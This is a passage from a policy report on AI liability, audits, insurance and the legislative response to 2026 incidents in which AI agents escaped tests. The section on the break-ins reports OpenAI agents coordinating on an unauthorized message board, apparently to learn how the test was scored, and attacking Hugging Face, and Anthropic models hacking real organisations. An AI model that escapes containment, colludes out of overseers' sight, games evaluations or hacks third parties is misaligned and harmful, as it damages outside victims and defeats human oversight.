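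### Proving cause and fault

A victim normally has to prove that a company was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm. If someone plans a cyberattack with a chatbot's help, the developer can argue that the attacker would have found the same advice elsewhere or that a customer had altered the model. The developer holds most of the records that could settle the question on its servers. Carelessness is also hard to prove, partly because courts often compare a company with others in its trade, and frontier developers have few agreed practices.

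In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such cases easier. It would have let courts order companies to hand over evidence about high-risk systems. If a victim showed that a company had broken a relevant duty of care, a court could also have presumed that the breach caused what the system did, unless the company proved otherwise. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October.

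The proposal had made little progress in more than two years, and many companies and some governments thought it unnecessary because the EU was already updating its general rules on defective products. Critics suspected American pressure, because the announcement came in the same week that JD Vance attacked AI regulation in Paris. The speech itself can't have been the cause, since the Commission adopted its plan the same day.

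The Commission had proposed those updated rules on the same day as the directive. They passed in 2024 and cover products, including software, sold from 9 December 2026. A victim has to prove only that a product was defective and caused the harm, and a court can presume either one if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. People injured by AI therefore lost less from the withdrawal than it might seem. But the new rules do not cover damage to property used only for business, so a European company in Hugging Face's position would still have to rely on national law.

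### Liability bills in Congress

The United States has no federal law on who pays when an AI system causes harm, so courts apply older law. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a case over the suicide of a boy who had used the company's chatbot. In 2025 a federal judge ruled that the app could count as a product and allowed the defective design claim to proceed. The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court has reviewed the ruling.

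The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would settle the question by classifying AI systems as products. According to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), a business sued for misusing or altering a system could ask the court to dismiss the claim if the developer was available and solvent. That would give businesses some reason to avoid developers that might go bankrupt after an accident.

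A draft bill that Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 would help victims in another way. Courts often expect someone who challenges a product's design to show that a reasonable alternative existed, which may be impossible with a frontier model because nobody may know how to build a safer one with the same abilities. Victims would not need to show an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable", according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). The bill would also cancel contract terms that unreasonably limit liability. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large AI provider's new terms already make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

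The break-ins of 2026 exposed a gap in criminal law too. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, mostly punishes people who act knowingly or intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended an attack on Hugging Face. On 1 October Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act to fill the gap. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* sets out its two tests:

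- an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage;
- a developer would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place.

A developer might be tempted to run fewer cyber tests, because the results could prove what it knew. The phrase "had reason to know" reduces that temptation, because a company could not escape liability just by avoiding the evidence. Murphy also said that executives could face prison. Unlike damages, that threat doesn't depend on how much money the company has.

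Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make developers liable when their AI systems cause harm through conduct that would be unlawful for a person, and it would leave state law in place, according to National Law Review. Courts might struggle to apply this test to AI systems, because whether a person's conduct is unlawful often depends on what the person intended.

None of these proposals has become law. Hawley's 30 September hearing ended without agreement on what to do next (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Trump opposes new rules, and people who want safer AI disagree about which rules they want. Hawley rejects any antitrust exemption for AI companies (MeriTalk, *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*), although developers might need one to agree to slow down together.

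The pace of AI progress explains little of this delay. A rule that developers must pay for harm they carelessly cause contains no computing threshold or list of tests to go out of date, so Congress could have passed it in 2023 and it would still apply to the models of 2026. But it would have exposed companies to claims of unknown size, which gave them a strong reason to oppose it.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

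Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI under existing law on 16 November 2026, four months after the Hugging Face break-in. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls it the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks. OpenAI already faced suits from eight states over ChatGPT's effects on users and more than 30 private suits over a mass shooting in British Columbia.

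Bonta chose two claims that avoid some of the usual difficulties of proof. The first, under the state's Unfair Competition Law, is partly that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and close monitoring. To prove this, he has to show that the company's conduct didn't match its promises, but not why the agents behaved as they did. The second is that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, a wrong that affects a community or a considerable number of people. This claim lets him argue from the risk to the public, whereas SB 53's reporting rules mostly apply after serious harm.

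California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI admitted to his office losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are the company's own reports of lost control, not confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages, but an ordinary investigation still produced a number that SB 53 had not made public.

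OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. This argument may help OpenAI against a charge of carelessness if the court compares it with its rivals, although a court can find a whole industry careless. The argument does not address the charge of misleading the public.

The penalty could be trivial or very large, depending on how a judge counts violations. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a judge counted only 80 losses of control against the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the penalty would be $400,000. But a judge might count each misleading statement as a violation. California won about $302 million from Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh because the courts counted more than 200,000 violations of this law and a related one.

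Bonta also wants a court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to order it to make its testing safer. The testing order could matter more than the penalties, since it might give OpenAI the kind of duty that SB 53 left out. But getting one could take a long time. Santa Clara County began California's public nuisance case against the makers of lead paint in 2000, and the companies settled in 2019. No court has yet ruled on the claims against OpenAI.

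### What an audit is worth, and who pays for it

A careful developer benefits from liability law only if it can prove that it was careful, and an independent audit is one way to do so. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that Mondaq describes as the first in the country to regulate who may audit AI. Under AB 1405, anyone who checks an AI system's compliance with California law must register with the state from 2029. Auditors must keep their reports for ten years. They may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, was responsible at the audited company for what is being audited.

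SB 813 adds a voluntary tier above registration. The state can recognize an auditor as an independent verification organisation if the auditor shows expertise in assessing AI risks. The state must publish the criteria by 1 May 2027. Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor.

SB 813 offers developers a vague legal benefit. If someone sues over harm from a model, the fact that the company had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. An earlier version of the bill would have given certified developers a defence against some injury claims.

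Suppose an audit makes a court ten percentage points less likely to find the company liable. For the developer with $5 billion in assets and a 10% chance of an accident, the benefit is 0.1 × 0.1 × $5 billion, or $50 million, which is probably more than the audit costs. But an auditor may find serious problems, and if the company ignores them, plaintiffs can use the findings against it, so companies with the worst problems to hide have the least reason to volunteer for an audit.

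Illinois avoids this difficulty by requiring large frontier developers to undergo yearly audits from 2028. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists this requirement alongside a pilot scheme in Connecticut, where a voluntary check can also help a company in civil cases, and a Virginia law that only orders a study.

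Compulsory audits can still fail if a company chooses and pays its own auditor. Kalkar and colleagues compare this arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate packages of mortgages, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could try another. This gave the agencies an incentive to be generous, and investors relied on ratings that greatly understated the risk.

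As a remedy, Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers pay compulsory fees into a common fund, whose administrator would choose and pay the evaluator. American drug companies also pay fees towards the FDA's reviews of their products but do not choose the reviewers. Kalkar and colleagues belong to organizations that work on AI evaluation, so they have an interest in guaranteed funding for it. But a field experiment supports the idea. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues studied pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. For one group of factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely than auditors under the usual system to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less.

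The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the method of payment alone mattered. In Gujarat, a second inspector could measure the same chimney and catch a false reading, but AI evaluators often have no agreed measurement to repeat. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet set up institutions to accredit AI evaluators, and that the few qualified people often share friends, former employers and opinions with the staff of the companies they assess. A common fund would make evaluators less dependent on developers' money but would not solve these problems.

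### Insurers are reluctant

Insurers could reward safety more directly than courts, because they would charge a careless company more before anything went wrong. So far, many of them have tried to avoid the risk. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to use standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policies for much of the American industry, to exclude harm caused by generative AI from ordinary business liability cover. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American had asked regulators for permission to use their own exclusions. WR Berkley's could apply to almost any use of AI, while AIG said it had no plans at that time to use its version.

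Insurers set prices from past losses, and they have few to study for AI agents. They also worry that many customers will make claims at once. One driver's crash doesn't make other drivers more likely to crash, but a fault in a widely used model could hit thousands of companies on the same day. Insurers' refusals to cover AI agents show that they can't price the risk with confidence, but not that the risk is high.

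A few specialist firms have begun to sell insurance for AI products. In 2025 the start-up Armilla offered a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays when an AI product performs much worse than expected. Another start-up, AIUC, tests AI agents against its own safety standard and insures those that pass. This is close to the incentive in the table, since a safer product gets a better deal. But these policies are meant for everyday business failures, such as a chatbot's bad advice or a data leak.

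Developers have little insurance against a catastrophe. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources thought the real figure was lower. That would cover at most 0.6% of a $50 billion harm.

Compulsory insurance would therefore need a public or shared scheme behind it, like the one the nuclear industry has. Owners of American nuclear plants must buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site, and if an accident cost more than that, they would all contribute to a pool, for a total of roughly $16 billion. So each owner has a reason to care about the others' safety. But the law limits what the industry has to pay, so the judgment-proof problem remains for larger accidents. A similar scheme for AI would still need someone to estimate the chance of disaster to set fair premiums.

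### Paying for beneficial uses

Governments can also reward useful work, often without having to predict which technology will succeed. With an advance order for a vaccine, for example, a government pays only if somebody develops one that works.

Prizes work in a similar way. From 2023 to 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software. In the final, the systems patched 43 flaws that the organizers had planted and found 18 real ones. The three winning teams shared $8.5 million. Brundage wanted governments to pay for this kind of work on a far larger scale.

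Research grants have also been modest. The US National Science Foundation's 2023 programme on the safety of learning systems offered $20 million, and part of that came from a private charity.

CalCompute, California's planned public computing cluster, still has no money. The state's expert panel suggested funding it with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay their auditors, according to CalMatters. Empire AI, a similar project in New York, began with about $400 million in public and private funds. A 10% surcharge would raise that much only if companies paid $4 billion in audit fees, and no company in California has to buy an audit yet. Becerra supported funding for CalCompute during his campaign, so he may find the money elsewhere.

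Procurement needs no new money, because governments can attach safety conditions to software they would buy anyway. The Trump administration has shown that a government can impose conditions quickly. In July 2025 the president ordered agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral, a condition unrelated to catastrophic risk. In February 2026 the administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon, as AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* notes. Anthropic lost that business because it had refused to drop safeguards against using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

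Public spending on AI safety is tiny compared with private investment in AI. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the June 2026 draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models. By an August count, California's AI companies had already attracted 3,660 times that amount in venture capital in 2026, or about $366 billion. The comparison exaggerates the imbalance somewhat, because much of the private money pays for chips and buildings, and companies also spend some of it on safety. In 2024, Schumer's group proposed spending $32 billion a year on AI research, which Congress has not provided. Even that would have been less than a tenth of the venture capital.

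Spending is low partly because the people who would benefit have little reason to lobby for it, a problem the economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose better defences against pandemics were worth $3.4 billion to Americans, or about $10 each. Hardly anyone would spend a day petitioning Congress over $10, especially when they would get the same protection by doing nothing. But a company that expects a liability law to cost it $1 billion can sensibly spend $10 million to stop it. Drug companies do lobby for vaccine orders, but a product that doesn't exist yet may have no manufacturer to argue for it.

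People are more likely to act politically when losses are concentrated on a small group. Residents near a planned data centre know that it would affect them and what they might lose. In November 2026, American voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring.

The tax system already gives the AI industry some public money that could be used to reward safety. Federal law lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment such as AI chips in the year they start using it, whether or not they use it safely. Democratic leaders on the tax committees want to reduce that benefit, and Senator Mark Warner's July 2026 bill would tie tax benefits for data centres to efficiency and sustainability standards. Neither plan would make tax benefits depend on how safely a company develops its models.

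## The AI agent break-ins of 2026: whether visible harm sped up law

A disaster can overcome the lobbying problem that Olson described, because it makes many people care about the same danger at once. Some campaigners expected AI policy to change in this way. The Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that tries to raise public concern about AI, surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe in 2025. In the foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), founder Sander Volten compared parts of the public to dry forest that one scandal or data breach could "set ablaze".

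A year later, AI agents escaped from tests and broke into other organizations' computers. By 4 December 2026, 141 days after the first public report, none of Congress, California, Britain or the European Union had imposed a new legal duty on developers in response.

### How a disaster can lead to a law

The best-known account is the political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). In his view, three things usually develop separately: officials come to see a condition as a problem, specialists work out proposals, and elections or campaigns change what politicians are willing to do. When all three coincide, a policy window opens, and a law that had no chance for years can pass within months. The window closes when attention moves elsewhere, so advocates need a finished proposal before it opens.

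In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied the events that open such windows, which he called focusing events. A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests worse harm to come, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. It gives advocates of change new evidence and makes it harder for their opponents to keep the subject quiet. But it is more likely to put a subject on the agenda than to get a law passed, and much depends on whether organized groups are ready to use it.

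The Exxon Valdez oil spill fits both accounts. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills. On 24 March 1989 the tanker ran aground off Alaska, and television viewers saw seabirds and otters covered in oil. President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act on 18 August 1990, 512 days after the spill.

A much worse event can also fail to produce a law, even when a proposal is ready and the public supports it. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Senators proposed wider background checks on gun buyers, which polls found about nine in ten Americans supported. Four months after the shooting, the proposal won 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed.

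### What happened, and how people found out

OpenAI's technical report dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. METR published an investigation in August. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored.

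On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. One model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems. Anthropic reported a fourth incident in September, and the EU's technology commissioner later mentioned others at Google DeepMind and Meta. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that agents from the major companies breached websites of private companies, research institutions and several government agencies.

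These incidents only partly match Birkland's definition. They were sudden and suggested that much worse harm was possible, but nobody reported a death or injury. They also had no obvious victims for television to show, since the evidence was mostly in computer logs.

The public and officials also did not learn of the incidents at the same time. Anthropic's earliest incident was more than three months old when the company disclosed it, and the European Commission learned of some cases from the press. An AI developer may be the only one who knows that its agents escaped, while an oil company cannot decide when people will notice a spill. Developers can therefore affect whether an incident becomes a focusing event.

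### The response in the first 141 days

The table counts days from Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July. It includes what companies did, because their pauses were among the first reactions.

| Reaction | Date in 2026 | Days | Does it bind anyone? | Under way before the disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act introduced in the House | 23 July | 7 | Only if it passes | Yes, as a June draft |
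| OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | 18 August | 33 | No, the company chose it | No |
| EU's first formal requests for information from developers | 24 August | 39 | Yes, the EU can fine a company that doesn't comply | Yes, the law fixed the starting date in 2024 |
| Anthropic reports halting outside cyber tests and pausing riskier training | 31 August | 46 | No, the company chose it | No |
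| California's two laws on AI auditors signed | 9 September | 55 | Auditors, but no developer has to hire one | Yes, as bills from 2025 |
| Senator Hawley opens an inquiry into OpenAI | By 11 September | Up to 57 | No new duty | No |
| California's executive order | 18 September | 64 | State agencies only | No |
| OpenAI pauses more training after another incident | By 25 September | 71 | No, the company chose it | No |
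| White House Accord | 29 September | 75 | No | No |
| Official confirms a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into AI companies | 30 September | 76 | No new duty, but it could lead to enforcement | Yes, according to a news report |
| Hawley and Murphy announce the AI Agent Accountability Act | 1 October | 77 | Only if it passes | No |
| British government tables a cyber bill amendment on AI incidents | 19 October | 95 | Only if it passes | The bill, but not the amendment |
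| EU questions OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins | 6 November | 113 | Yes, under existing law | The law, but not the questions |
| California sues OpenAI | 16 November | 123 | OpenAI, if the state wins | No, but it relies on older laws |
| California's recommendations | 18 November | 125 | No | No |

The companies made sacrifices when they paused. Pointer reports that OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, its newest model, and postponed the public share sale it had planned for this year. A regulator with emergency powers might have ordered something similar, but because the pauses were voluntary, OpenAI and Anthropic could also decide when the danger was over.

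Several of the quicker official actions had little to do with the break-ins. The FRONTIER Act appeared within a week because its sponsors had already published a draft. The EU's powers began on 2 August, a date already set in the AI Act. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry, which an official confirmed to Reuters in September, began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, according to Axios. Illinois's audit law also came too early to be a response, since the FRONTIER Act's sponsors already listed it among the laws their bill would override.

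This is partly what Kingdon would have expected, since prepared proposals move first when a policy window opens. But crediting the break-ins with every measure that followed would overstate their effect.

The responses that began afterwards have mostly consisted of gathering information and making proposals. House Democrats' request for incident reports within 48 hours does not bind the companies. In November more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. According to Lau and colleagues, it will respond rapidly to incidents, using members' contacts in industry and intelligence to find the cause and advise Congress. The caucus itself cannot compel a company to answer.

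Other members of Congress have written bills aimed at similar incidents. According to Crowell & Moring, the Stop Rogue AI Act, from New Jersey Democrat Josh Gottheimer, would have NIST write standards for organizations that use AI agents. The standards would require several layers of security, so that a single failure would not let an agent through. A bill from Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, would make it easier to report and track AI flaws, but participation would be voluntary. Neither bill has become law, and Congress had little time to pass anything because it was in recess for part of the autumn before the midterm elections.

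The best evidence that the break-ins sped up policy comes from California. Sixty-four days after the disclosure, Newsom ordered a study of powers much like those he had vetoed in 2024, including a wider definition of a reportable incident that would cover escapes like the one in July. The timing and content of the order suggest that the break-ins influenced him, though legislators had not taken up his bill by 4 December.

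### Opinion before and after the break-ins

If the break-ins had shocked the public, polls taken after July should show more worry than earlier ones. The most widely quoted poll, by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, questioned US adults from 24 to 28 September. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to make sure AI stays under human control.

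Polls had found similar views before the summer's news. In February, 63% of US adults said AI was advancing "too quickly", according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). YouGov (2026) put the share at 71% in May. Three years earlier, Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 72% of voters preferred to slow AI development and 8% to speed it up. A think tank that favours caution commissioned that poll.

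| Poll | When | Who answered | Answers offered or reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think-tank poll in Axios | 18–21 July 2023 | 1,001 voters | Slow down or speed up development | 72% slow down |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026 | US adults | Too quickly, too slowly, about the right pace, not sure | 63% too quickly |
| YouGov | 9–11 May 2026 | US adults | Too fast or too slow, among others | 71% too fast |
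| AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026 | US adults | Too fast, about right, too slow | 64% too fast |

The February and September polls differ in how they handled people who were unsure. In February, Pew Research Center (2026) included "not sure" among the answers, and 16% chose it. AP-NORC's three reported answers in September add up to 99%, so it can have recorded very few people as unsure. Among those who gave a view in February, 75% thought AI was advancing too quickly, compared with 65% in September. These figures give no sign that worry rose, but they don't show that it fell either, because unsure people in September may have picked "about right" when they had no better choice.

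Opinion on regulation looks just as steady. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, and 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. In October, 66% of registered voters wanted more regulation, according to National Law Review. No pollster in this group asked the same question just before and just after the break-ins, so a change of a few points could have gone unnoticed, though a large swing would be harder to miss.

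The biggest recent change in public concern came much earlier. Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked people whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, to 52% the following summer. It stayed within two points of that level for the next three years and was 52% in June 2026. Most of the rise therefore came before the three years this report covers, and governments had heard about it well before the break-ins.

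How worried the public seems about AI depends on which risk a poll asks about and how its answers are counted. In a 2025 survey of 1,509 adults, Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* found that 85% were concerned about losing human oversight, but only 58% were more than "somewhat" concerned. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, but only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

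Many people also want things that are hard to combine. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a mid-September survey of 2,051 adults, most of whom worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the United States must develop it faster than China. A senator who wants to slow AI down and a president who wants to speed it up can both claim public support.

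### Why widespread concern may not move politicians

The concern about AI that people report to pollsters differs from its salience, which is how much the issue affects their votes or their priorities for government. A politician can safely ignore a worry that 80% of voters share if hardly any of them will vote on it.

In a June 2025 Seismic Foundation survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which analyses the survey, argues that when the public gives an issue little weight, lobbyists and officials largely decide what happens. This would help explain how companies could weaken popular safety bills in California and New York without turning many voters against the governors.

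Some safety advocates go further and say that worry about loss of control has fallen from 67% to 36% in two years, figures they attribute to the Seismic Foundation. The foundation's own publications do not support the claim. In its press release for the 2025 survey, 67% is the share of parents who would worry if their child had a romantic relationship with an AI. The foundation carried out that survey in a single month, so the survey alone could not have measured a two-year trend. In the November 2025 paper, two of whose authors work for the foundation, Trippenbach and colleagues describe concern about loss of control as "holding steady" at around 60% in various polls. They also mention polls in which concern about AI harms fell, but none in which it fell by close to half.

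Even steady concern about loss of control may not make people act. In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, people saw four of the messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about human extinction had the lowest average score.

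They also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" barely moved during the Bletchley summit, while searches for "AI suicide" surged and those for "AI regulation" rose after news of a teenager's suicide following long conversations with a chatbot. Search figures are a rough guide to political priorities, as they acknowledge, and choosing a message in a survey is much easier than writing to Congress. Both results also predate the break-ins. A real attack by escaped agents may make loss of control seem less abstract, which would fit the large share of Americans who now see a high risk of AI hacking.

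### Data centres and the November elections

The November 2026 exit polls seem to show that AI became an important issue for voters. In an NBC poll, 23% of voters called it crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called it a major factor. The combined 56% is far more than the earlier surveys would suggest.

But the question did not ask about safety separately. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* says it covered both AI and data centres, while Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* mentions only data centres. Someone worried about an electricity bill could have given the same answer as someone worried about rogue agents. A voter can also consider several subjects major factors, so the result does not mean that AI decided 56% of votes.

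The other evidence is mostly about data centres. In the same poll, 76% said they would oppose one in their community. Ten states had a total of 41 local measures to restrict them on ballots, and by one count voters sided against the industry on all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. The measures covered bans, energy use and public approval for construction, not how companies test their models.

Even data centres mattered less to voters than other issues. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) calls them a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most important one. Nazzaro and Frazin report that voters cared most about the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy. A pre-election poll in Wisconsin found strong opposition to data centres, but voters ranked the issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

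Still, opposition to data centres is partly about AI itself. The CBS exit poll found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good also opposed having a data centre nearby. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI and has managed a Republican Senate campaign, thinks data centres represent both rising energy prices and voters' fear of losing their jobs to AI. He campaigns for AI safeguards, so he has a reason to see wider concern about AI in the results, but even he stresses jobs and energy prices more than agents escaping control.

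Politicians responded quickly to this pressure. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said in 2025 that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced that Texas would stop issuing new permits for data centres. The campaign group Public Citizen found that the state had still issued some, and Texas then shut down its automatic permit system. Abbott still lost to a Democrat who had promised a moratorium on construction. No AI company has faced a comparable change of policy over its safety tests, perhaps because few voters feel the effects of those tests where they live.

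Trippenbach and colleagues hope that pressure over everyday harms will also lead to rules against catastrophes. A law prompted by chatbots that harm children might require testing and audits and impose liability, which would also be useful for more dangerous models. They admit that such campaigns could end with shallow measures, such as age limits. Campaigns against data centres could also end this way. A moratorium in one state may only move construction to another, and it does not give anyone the power to inspect a model. The main benefit for safety advocates may be indirect, because the elections gave the House and Senate to a party more willing to regulate AI.

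### How much five months can show

Compared with earlier disasters that led to federal laws, the response to the break-ins is not yet unusually slow:

| Event | Law that followed | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 | USA PATRIOT Act, 26 October 2001 | 45 |
| Bankruptcy of the energy company Enron, 2 December 2001 | Sarbanes-Oxley Act on company accounts, 30 July 2002 | 240 |
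| Exxon Valdez oil spill, 24 March 1989 | Oil Pollution Act, 18 August 1990 | 512 |
| Hugging Face's disclosure, 16 July 2026 | None by 4 December 2026 | 141 so far |

A law passed in all of these cases, so they cannot show how often disasters lead to laws. These disasters also did far more visible damage than the break-ins. The 2001 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, and Enron's collapse wiped out many employees' savings. In July 2026, the most obvious victim was a technology company, and within two months Nvidia agreed to buy it for almost $13 billion.

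The break-ins were therefore more a warning than a disaster, and they do not show what governments would do after an AI system killed many people. But they are evidence against the hope that a frightening near miss would quickly lead to binding rules. Proposals were ready, most of the public already wanted AI to slow down, and even the heads of leading companies were asking governments to act. Congress still lacked enough political support, because the president opposed new rules and few members expected to lose their seats over AI safety.

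Political support for AI regulation may be growing. Nat Purser, who directs US policy at AVERI, told AP that she was more hopeful about federal rules than a year earlier because the public was more engaged and because of the new state laws. Phil Aroneanu of Irreplaceable, the group campaigning to halt frontier AI development, expects opposition to regulation to "break dramatically" once it starts to weaken. Both are advocates, and Trump could still veto a bill passed by Congress.

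If Congress passes a safety law in 2027, researchers will struggle to tell how much the break-ins contributed, because voters angry about electricity bills helped elect the new majority and the companies issued their own warnings in the same months. A better test would compare what legislators wrote before and after July. If the new bills require companies to report escapes that hurt nobody, as California's recommendations do, the break-ins will probably have influenced what the law covers, even if they did little to speed it up.

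## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The seven attempts ran into many of the same obstacles, but few of these could stop a measure alone. In the two tables below, an obstacle is "decisive" if the measure would probably have succeeded, or taken effect on time, without it. It is "contributing" if it weakened or delayed the measure, and "absent" if there is no clear sign that it mattered. These ratings are judgements about what would otherwise have happened, and informed readers could dispute several of them.

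The first table covers what governments knew and could test.

| Case | Speed of the technology | Missing technical standards | Missing expertise in government |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: broad bill vetoed, narrow law passed | Contributing: computing thresholds can date quickly | Contributing: critics said the necessary tests did not exist | Absent: leading researchers helped to write the bill |
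| Washington: no lasting federal duty | Contributing: models change faster than Congress legislates | Absent: a duty to report needs no standard | Contributing: companies know far more than members |
| European Union: high-risk rules postponed | Contributing: legislators had to add general-purpose models midway | Decisive: companies could not tell what the law required | Contributing: late national authorities |
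| Britain: promised bill never introduced | Absent: ministers gave other reasons | Absent: the existing tests could have become compulsory | Absent: it has a strong testing institute |
| Voluntary pledges: weak, late or withdrawn | Contributing: new models arrive before long studies end | Contributing: tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a limit | Absent: companies employ the experts |
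| Liability: no federal AI law, EU directive withdrawn | Absent: a rule against carelessness does not go out of date | Contributing: few agreed practices to judge a developer by | Absent: courts would apply the rule |
| Break-ins: no new duty after 141 days | Absent: a bill covering escapes appeared within a week | Absent: reporting an escape needs no standard | Contributing: officials relied on the companies' accounts |

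The second covers politics.

| Case | Organised opposition | Veto points | Rivalry between firms or states | Low salience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Decisive: most large developers fought the broad bill | Decisive: one governor could stop it | Contributing: fear of hurting the state's industry | Contributing: few voters punished the veto |
| Washington | Contributing: well-funded lobbying | Decisive: committees, the filibuster and the president | Contributing: fear of falling behind China | Contributing: few seats depended on it |
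| European Union | Contributing: more than 40 company heads asked for a delay | Absent: the institutions agreed within eight months | Contributing: worry about competitiveness | Contributing: more visible harms got faster rules |
| Britain | Contributing: a copyright dispute held up the bill | Absent: large majority, no presidential veto | Decisive: ministers put investment and Washington first | Contributing: breaking the promise cost little |
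| Voluntary pledges | Absent: companies helped to write the promises | Absent: each company decides for itself | Decisive: Anthropic would not pause alone | Contributing: broken promises cost little |
| Liability | Contributing: companies feared claims of unknown size | Decisive: no agreement in Congress or among EU institutions | Absent: only a suspicion of American pressure on the EU | Contributing: future victims do not lobby |
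| Break-ins | Contributing: companies wanted rules, but not always strict ones | Decisive: the same Congress and president | Contributing: the White House wanted speed | Decisive: nobody died, and voters cared more about other issues |

Veto points were decisive in four cases, but three of those involve the same Congress, so those three are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. Neither the speed of AI nor a lack of expertise was decisive in any case.

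### What the contrasts rule out

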